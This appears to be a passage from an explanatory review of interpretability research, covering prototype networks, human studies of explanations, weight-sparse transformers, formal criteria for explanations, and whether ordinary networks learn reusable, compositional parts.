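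In their other experiment, which involved no attacker, they compressed the training images of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves marks that people barely see. When they gave the network uncompressed versions of test images from those species, the scores of the matching prototypes dropped sharply. The network had been relying partly on the compression marks, but its explanation still showed a patch of bird. A hospital whose x-rays come from two different machines could run into the same problem.

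Hoffmann and colleagues illustrate both effects with selected examples from three networks, which show that the failures happen but give little indication of how often. They found that adversarial training and more varied training images made the explanations more robust but reduced accuracy somewhat.

### Asking people to pick the right explanation

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether such explanations help people notice mistakes. They ran 19 studies, each with 50 participants recruited online, and compared four methods. GradCAM draws a heatmap of the regions that mattered to an ordinary network. BagNet collects evidence from small patches and also produces heatmaps. The other two were ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree.

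In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four classes and had to pick the correct class, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Kim and colleagues used bird species and hid their names so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew.

| Task | GradCAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
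|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions that people believed | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Wrong predictions that people believed | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Right class picked out of four (model correct) | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. ProtoPNet produced the largest gap between how often they believed correct and wrong predictions, but at 19.6 points it was still far from reliable. In the distinction task, people did better with GradCAM, a heatmap for an ordinary network, than with any of the three models with interpretable designs. When GradCAM's network was wrong, however, they picked the right class only 26.4% of the time, about the same as guessing.

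For ProtoTree, people's ratings of how similar two patches looked had almost no relation to the model's scores (a correlation of 0.06). Participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so their difficulty was in understanding what the parts were rather than how the tree combined them.

The comparison is not entirely even. The full ProtoTree has 511 decision points, so Kim and colleagues showed participants the model's path through the tree and let them make only the last two decisions. *HIVE* also hid ProtoPNet's numerical scores. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that this differs from how these networks classify an image, and that people give unreliable answers when they rate something as vague as similarity on a fine scale. The objection weakens the similarity results more than those from the distinction task, in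 which participants chose one of four classes.

In 2021, Wen Shen and co-authors tried to make each filter in a convolutional network keep one meaning without using part labels. Their training sorts the filters into groups and rewards filters in the same group for responding to the same region of an image, and filters in different groups for responding to different regions. A filter passes the test if its strongest responses fall on the same part, such as a bird's head, across images. This checks whether the part is recognisable, but ProtoPNet's sensitivity to compression marks shows that a response in the right place can still depend on the wrong feature.

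### Few connections instead of named parts

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited how many connections a language model may have and then looked for parts in the result, without naming any parts in advance. An ordinary transformer is dense, so nearly all its weights (the strengths of its connections) are nonzero and each neuron affects many others. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with a dense model and lowered the share of weights they kept until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. They also kept only about a quarter of the neurons' outputs active at a time.

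Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform the task. A circuit here is a set of neurons and channels with the connections between them. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average value and required a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Circuits in the sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit's components badly damaged performance, so the model depended on them.

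The quotation-mark circuit has 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention step uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value from there, so the model outputs the matching mark.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over all the preceding text, and outputs two brackets if the average is high enough. Because extra text can dilute the average, Gao and colleagues predicted that the complete model would wrongly close a very long nested list with one bracket, and it did. They could also cause an error by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment. The long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. Knowing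 the parts let people predict a mistake before seeing it, which is better evidence of understanding than a neat diagram.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. For a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same improves both, but Gao and colleagues couldn't keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

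They also studied only three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. Some concepts were still spread over several components. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes somewhat beyond hand-picked circuits by testing single weights in sparse models. It finds that a substantial share of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, which isn't true of dense models.

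One possible way around this drawback is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with small networks that translate between their internal states. In a first trial, Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's quotation-mark channel from double to single and used these networks to carry the change over to the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark.

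With a concept bottleneck, people choose the concepts and label data for them before training, but training may still make a named score encode something else. A sparse transformer takes more computation instead of labels, and people name its components after training, when they can check each name against what the component does. The designer therefore can't leave out a concept by forgetting to list it, but nothing guarantees that the components will match concepts people can name. A doctor who wants to know about bone spurs would still be better served by a model with a score for bone spurs, provided that the score doesn't also encode other information.

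### What a formal account requires of an explanation

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, define what an explanation by parts has to satisfy. They separate a model's syntax, meaning its components and how they connect, from its semantics, meaning the function that each component computes. An explanation assigns human terms in two ways. One mapping, I_S, goes from the components in the diagram to human terms. The other, I_C, goes from the functions to human terms. The two must agree:

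I_S(component) = I_C(what the component computes).

In the four-bit tree, the lower nodes computed NOT AND instead of AND, so a label based on a node's place in the diagram would contradict one based on its outputs.

The description "a mathematical function" agrees with every component but is too vague to explain any of them. Gauderis and colleagues therefore also require that someone could rebuild each component's function from the explanation alone, to within a tolerance ε. A leaky wheel score fails this test because someone given only the label "wheel" would build a detector that treats bicycles and prams alike, which the leaky score doesn't do. Choosing the tolerance takes some care because small errors in many components can add up.

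The best explanation that meets these conditions is the shortest. Its length is the total number of bits needed to describe the diagram, describe each component's function, and relate those functions to human concepts. Gauderis and colleagues work through a small classifier with 64 inputs that names an animal and its colour. They count 8 bits for each parameter and 16 for each component or connection.

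| Description of the classifier | Diagram | Parameters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 48 | 2,048 | 2,096 bits |
| Animal and colour parts that share a hidden layer | 160 | 1,664 | 1,824 bits |
| Separate animal and colour parts | 144 | 1,600 | 1,744 bits |

Splitting the block makes the diagram longer but shortens the parameters by more. Removing the unnecessary link between colour and animal then shortens both.

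The table leaves out the number of bits needed to relate the parts to human concepts, which is the hardest quantity to measure because it depends on the reader. A shorter description is a better explanation only if it saves more bits than it adds to that number. Gauderis and colleagues suggest choosing a code that gives short descriptions to structures people tend to find readable, such as sparse ones. Compression is guaranteed to help if the code orders models as people would, but only studies with people can establish whether the code does this.

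They also cite Danhofer and colleagues' theorem as a reason to expect that a manageable diagram exists, though the theorem doesn't help anyone find it or name its parts.

### The case for structured models in AI alignment

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, have a particular reason to want readable models. If they could find a system's knowledge and goals, they could check them before relying on its behaviour. Thane Ruthenis's 2025 research agenda on standalone world-models builds on this hope. The idea is to learn a model of the world without an agent that pursues goals, and to organise it into levels of abstraction that people can navigate. People could then look up the concepts they care about instead of searching for them in the weights.

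Built-in parts may not make a capable model easier to understand, because the model may learn complex computation that its readable structure doesn't show. This happened on a small scale with the concept bottleneck on Shapes3D. Its short list of concepts was accurate, but information about the answer also passed through them in a way that reading the concepts didn't reveal. This leakage arose without any training to deceive, because it improved accuracy and nothing in training discouraged it. A more capable network would probably find more ways to leak information.

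A supporter can reply that a very complex model can still be well organised. A programmer can't keep a large program in mind, but can repair one function without reading the rest, as long as that function affects the others only through its stated inputs and outputs. In Gauderis and colleagues' terms, the whole explanation can be long, provided each component is short and the connections are few.

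This is a good reply to the worry about size, but it assumes that the stated connections are the only ones, and leakage violates that assumption. Sparse transformers come closer to satisfying it, because a weight of zero carries no signal. Even in these models, the four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the task uses 9. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283, and other components that Gao and colleagues left out of their description add 1,217. They think the bracket circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance, and they don't rule out that more capable models do some things in ways that have no simple description.

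## Whether ordinary networks learn parts without being built for them

Building parts into a network makes most sense if ordinary training wouldn't produce them. If an ordinary network already divides a task into reusable parts, a built-in decomposition adds little except the risk of dividing the task wrongly.

Accuracy on familiar data can't show whether a network has learned parts. A network that recognises every bicycle in a test may have a wheel detector, or it may compare each photograph with whole bicycles from its training data. Researchers have therefore looked for representations of parts inside trained networks and tested whether networks can handle new combinations of familiar things.

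### How to search for parts, and what can go wrong

| Method | What researchers do | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | Freeze the network and search for a small set of weights that can do one part of the task | Run the same search on an untrained network |
| Probe | Train a simple model to read a structure, such as a tree, from the network's internal states | Train the same probe on shuffled labels |
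| Removal | Delete the part and measure the damage | Delete something of the same size at random |

Each method can find parts that aren't there if it is used without its control. Choosing which weights to keep is a kind of training, so a mask may get an untrained network to do some of the task. A probe is also trained, and may learn patterns in the labels that have little to do with the network. Removing a part can lower performance just by disturbing the network, whatever the part did.

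### Learning the same sum twice

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, used masks to find the weights responsible for particular functions. They trained a network on a whole task, froze its weights and gave each weight a score lᵢ. The mask keeps a weight with probability 1/(1 + e^(−lᵢ)), which starts at 0.9. Further training changes only the scores, to minimise

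L_part + α Σ lᵢ,

where L_part is the error on one part of the task and α sets the penalty for keeping weights. Weights that this part doesn't need drop out. Inverting the final mask removes the module and leaves the rest of the network.

The researchers looked for specialisation, in which different functions use different weights, and reuse, in which the same function always uses the same weights. One network learned to add and multiply two-digit numbers. The two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the layers between them, so the network had specialised to some degree.

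Csordás and his co-authors tested whether networks reuse what they learn by training them to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each. A programmer would write one addition routine and call it twice, but the networks learned addition twice. In an LSTM, a network that processes its input over several steps, removing the weights for the first sum cut accuracy on that sum to 2% and left accuracy on the second at 100%. In a simpler feedforward network, accuracy was 20% on the first sum and 94% on the second.

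Their explanation is that routing is hard to learn. To reuse an addition module, a network must bring numbers to it from different places without changing how it represents them. In an ordinary network, the same weights both move information and transform it. If this is right, it supports building in the routing, but not necessarily the parts.

The same problem appeared with SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice" that a network must translate into actions ("JUMP JUMP"). Csordás and colleagues trained networks on all kinds of commands, then searched for a mask that kept only the weights needed for a smaller set, in which "jump" appears only by itself while other actions appear in combinations. With the mask applied, accuracy on commands such as "jump twice" dropped sharply, although the remaining weights should have handled them if the network had a general rule for "twice". In the LSTM,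 the mask had removed almost half of the output weights for the JUMP action.

They conclude that the network had learned separate weights for particular combinations. The evidence is good but not conclusive. The penalty favours a small set of weights, so the search may discard weights that belong to a general rule if the network can carry out the simpler commands without them.

### Separate tests for "inside" and "touching"

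Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) got a more favourable result in *Break It Down*. They trained networks to pick the odd one out of four images. In one task, three images show a shape inside another shape and touching it, and the fourth breaks this rule. A network could learn separate tests for "inside" and "touching", or a single template for the combination.

For each network, Lepori and his co-authors searched for a mask selecting weights that could test for "inside" while ignoring "touching", and then removed those weights. If the network handles the two tests separately, the removal should damage its test for "inside" and largely spare its test for "touching". They did the same with sentences, using rules such as that a singular subject takes a singular verb.

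ResNet-50, an image network, and BERT-small, a small language model, generally showed the expected pattern, though not for every rule. When the task combined touching with the number of shapes, a small subnetwork tested for touching, but counting was spread more widely. Three sets of results did not differ significantly from those for untrained networks, so without that control the evidence would have looked stronger than it was. Pretraining on text gave BERT-small more clearly separate subnetworks, while pretraining on images had no clear benefit.

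The two papers draw nearly opposite conclusions. Lepori and colleagues suggest that networks may learn compositional solutions without special mechanisms, and object that Csordás and his co-authors never searched SCAN networks for a specific operation such as "repeat". The objection is fair, but Lepori and colleagues' own experiments don't test reuse, because each network learned only one rule and so had no second rule in which to reuse the weights for "inside".

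Both papers therefore give evidence of some specialisation, but only the earlier one tested reuse, and its result was negative. Reuse matters more than specialisation for sample efficiency, because a network that learns wheels separately for each type of vehicle needs examples of each type.

### Splitting a classifier into one component per class

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, turn the question into a test that a classifier passes or fails. They make one copy of the network for each class and mask all but the units needed to recognise that class. The combined model picks the class whose masked copy gives the highest score.

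To pass, the combined model must disagree with the original on at most 10% of the inputs about which the original is least certain (the lowest fifth). These are the inputs on which small changes are most likely to alter the answer. Each component must also lose at least 30% of its units, and no two components may overlap by more than 0.5, where

overlap = units in both components / units in either component.

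The limit on overlap is necessary because one pruning method disagreed with the original on only 1% of uncertain inputs but produced nearly identical components, with an overlap of 0.99.

Only one of four combinations of network and task passed. BERT-small could be split when it sorted text into the 14 classes of the DBPedia dataset, with 5.2% disagreement and a largest overlap of 0.36. The same architecture failed when it sorted news stories into four classes, with 21.3% disagreement. Two image networks, ResNet-34 and the vision transformer DeiT-small, failed on CIFAR-10. Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers can be split and vision models can't, but one of their two language tests also failed.

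Even the pass is weaker evidence than it seems. Each component kept half of its units. Two random halves would share about a quarter of all units and together cover about three quarters, giving an overlap of 0.33. The components were therefore about as distinct as random halves. They may have worked because the network has many redundant units rather than a separate part for each class. The baselines don't include random halves, which would be a useful control.

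A failed search doesn't prove that a network can't be split. On DBPedia, starting the search from the network's largest weights instead of treating all units equally made the same network fail, raising the disagreement to 12.7% and the overlap to 0.92. And since each component here stands for a whole class, a pass wouldn't show that the network reuses anything between classes.

### Finding a tree in a language model

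In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced a probe for dependency trees, which are grammatical trees that link each word to the word it depends on. In "The dog chased a cat", "the" depends on "dog", "a" depends on "cat", and both nouns depend on "chased". *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) defines the distance between two words as the number of steps along the tree. The distance from "the" to "cat" is three steps, through "dog" and "chased".

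The probe learns a matrix B that makes

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ distance between words i and j,

where hᵢ is the model's internal vector for word i. The square is there because it lets a tree fit into ordinary space. Suppose each link has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. The path from "the" to "cat" then has three perpendicular steps, and by Pythagoras' theorem its squared length is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

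To score the distance probe, researchers join the words by the tree with the smallest total length and count the correct links. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) applies this method to large language models. Distances don't show which of two linked words depends on the other. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) describes a second probe, which reads a word's depth in the tree from the squared length of its vector. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) explains a later version of the distance probe, the Polar Probe, which also predicts the type and direction of each link.

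Syntactic probes learn from correct trees, and the tests on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model showed that a model may not depend on what a probe can read. Yet people often take a successful probe as evidence that a model encodes syntax, according to *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021).

### Removing the tree from a reasoning model

In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) combined probes with removal. They gave language models small trees of numbered nodes and asked for the shortest path between nodes. Probes trained on the models' internal states recovered the distance between nodes and the depth of each node much better than probes trained on shuffled nodes. Distance probes trained on trees one or two levels deep also worked on trees three or four levels deep, but depth probes worked only weakly on the deeper trees.

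In a family of three reasoning models, the largest solved 88.5% of the problems and the smallest solved 22.7%. The distance probe's error in the largest model was about a third of its error in the smallest. But every prompt included a drawing of the tree, so the result shows that a model can represent a hierarchy it has been given but doesn't show that it can discover one.

To test whether the models use this structure, Dawes and colleagues deleted the directions that the probes had found and had the models answer again. On tree problems, this did about as much damage as deleting the same number of directions along which the models' states vary most. They repeated the test on school mathematics problems, where another language model had judged which steps of each solution depended on which, and on questions about the common ancestor of two nodes in a tree. The table gives the share of originally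 correct answers that became wrong.

| Model and task | Probed directions removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| 14B reasoning model, mathematics | 5.49% | 2.75% |
| 14B chat model, mathematics | 33.77% | 6.23% |
| 14B reasoning model, common ancestor | 48.48% | 27.27% |

For the reasoning model on mathematics, the figures amount to about 20 and 10 wrong answers out of 364, so the difference could be partly chance. Removing both depth and distance did slightly less harm (4.40%) than removing distance alone. The chat model's result is much clearer, but Dawes and his co-authors think it shows that this model's computation is more fragile, not that it represents hierarchy better.

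The common-ancestor result shows why it matters to test wrong answers too. Removing the probed directions made 16 of 33 correct answers wrong but also corrected 16 of 49 wrong ones, so overall accuracy didn't change. The directions clearly affect the answers, but they don't make this model better at the task. Dawes and his co-authors accept that a structure can be readable without mattering equally to behaviour.

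Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) come closer to showing reuse in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*. They gave models word patterns such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same rule (ABBA) with different words. A probe trained on one vocabulary recognised the rules in the other most accurately in the middle layers, where the words were harder to decode from the activations. So the models represent the rule partly independently of the words.

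Zhang and colleagues also removed attention heads, the components that move information between words. Reasoning got worse when they removed heads that seemed to combine information than when they removed random heads. But they chose those heads by how the strength of their outputs varied together, not by whether the heads carried the word patterns, so the result doesn't prove that the model reasons with the rules the probe found.

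### More images or more combinations?

Testing a network on new combinations avoids the problem of searching inside it. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained ResNet-50 on images that vary in two properties, such as colour and shape, and controlled how many of the possible combinations appeared in training. When each property had three values and each value appeared in training with two of its three possible partners, accuracy was close to 100% on familiar combinations but fell by around 78% for recognising digits in new colours.

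More images of the same combinations hardly helped. With one partner per value, accuracy was still 60% to 80% lower on new combinations even with four times as many training images. More combinations helped a lot, as the table shows. The middle column shows results for a probe trained on examples of every combination to read each property from the network's features.

| Share of combinations in training | Properties readable by a probe | Accuracy on new combinations |
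|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | Poorly (under 80%) | About chance |
| 25–75% | Almost perfectly | 60–80% |
| Above 75% | Almost perfectly | Above 90% on most datasets |

In the middle range, the features contain everything needed to identify both properties, yet the network still gets many new combinations wrong. These figures are also somewhat optimistic, because Uselis and colleagues chose the best point in training using the test results.

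The networks that did well on new combinations had an additive structure: the vector for a red square was close to a vector for "red" plus a vector for "square". If this holds exactly, a network can work out the vector for a combination it has never seen:

blue square = blue circle − red circle + red square.

Uselis and co-authors proved that a model can classify every new combination correctly after seeing each value paired with only two others in training, provided its features are exactly additive and the vectors for the separate values are sufficiently independent. The networks they trained needed far more pairings because they first had to learn such features. Large pretrained networks, including CLIP and DINOv2, had this structure only in part. They did better on new combinations than a network trained from scratch, but they also improved with more varied examples.

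### When scaling works

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) seem to disagree, since their paper is called *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They trained plain networks on artificial tasks, each made by combining a few modules from a fixed set:

f(x) = Ω ReLU(Σ zₖ Θₖ x).

Each module Θₖ is a table of weights, zₖ is its strength in the task, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and Ω turns the result into the output. The network receives x and a description of the task but has no built-in modules. When each task combined up to three of 16 modules, large enough networks scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on new combinations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

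A theorem helps to explain why larger networks needn't simply memorise more. For a given accuracy, the number of neurons a network needs to combine the modules grows only in proportion to the number of modules. There are 560 ways to choose three modules from 16 and 4,960 ways to choose three from 32, so doubling the modules multiplies the combinations to memorise by almost nine but at most roughly doubles the size of the compositional solution. The theorem proves that this solution exists, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

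The two papers mostly agree, but they mean different things by "more data". Redhardt and colleagues increased the number of different tasks, which adds combinations, while the other paper's failed experiment added images of the same combinations. Varied combinations also helped on SQOOP.

Redhardt and his co-authors also identify which combinations the training data must include. Every module has to appear, and the modules must not fall into groups that never mix. If modules 1 to 8 occur only with each other, and so do modules 9 to 16, different rules for combining the two groups can fit the training data equally well. Performance dropped noticeably when a few modules were rare, but not when some were unusually common.

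Real data may not meet these conditions. Uselis and colleagues found that most pairs of nouns and adjectives never occur in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images. Rare or missing pairs include "tiny seat" and "melted apple". Built-in structure could help most where such gaps are common and nobody can collect the missing combinations. Architecture still affects how much data a network needs. In Redhardt and colleagues' experiments, transformers improved faster with scale than plain networks.

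### Parts that nobody thought to look for

With masks and probes, researchers can find only what they specify. Lepori and his co-authors had to choose "inside" and "touching" before they could search for them, and a tree probe needs trees that people have already drawn. A network that divides the task differently may seem to have no parts. Weight-sparse transformers partly avoid this problem because people name the components only after training.

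Networks may learn parts that few people would have chosen. Csordás and his co-authors removed the weights needed only for aeroplanes from networks trained on CIFAR-10. The networks then often classified aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. One possible explanation is that the remaining weights recognise blue backgrounds and that the networks use them for all three classes. A blue-background detector would be a reusable part that helps on this dataset, but someone searching for parts of an aeroplane, such as wings, would miss it.
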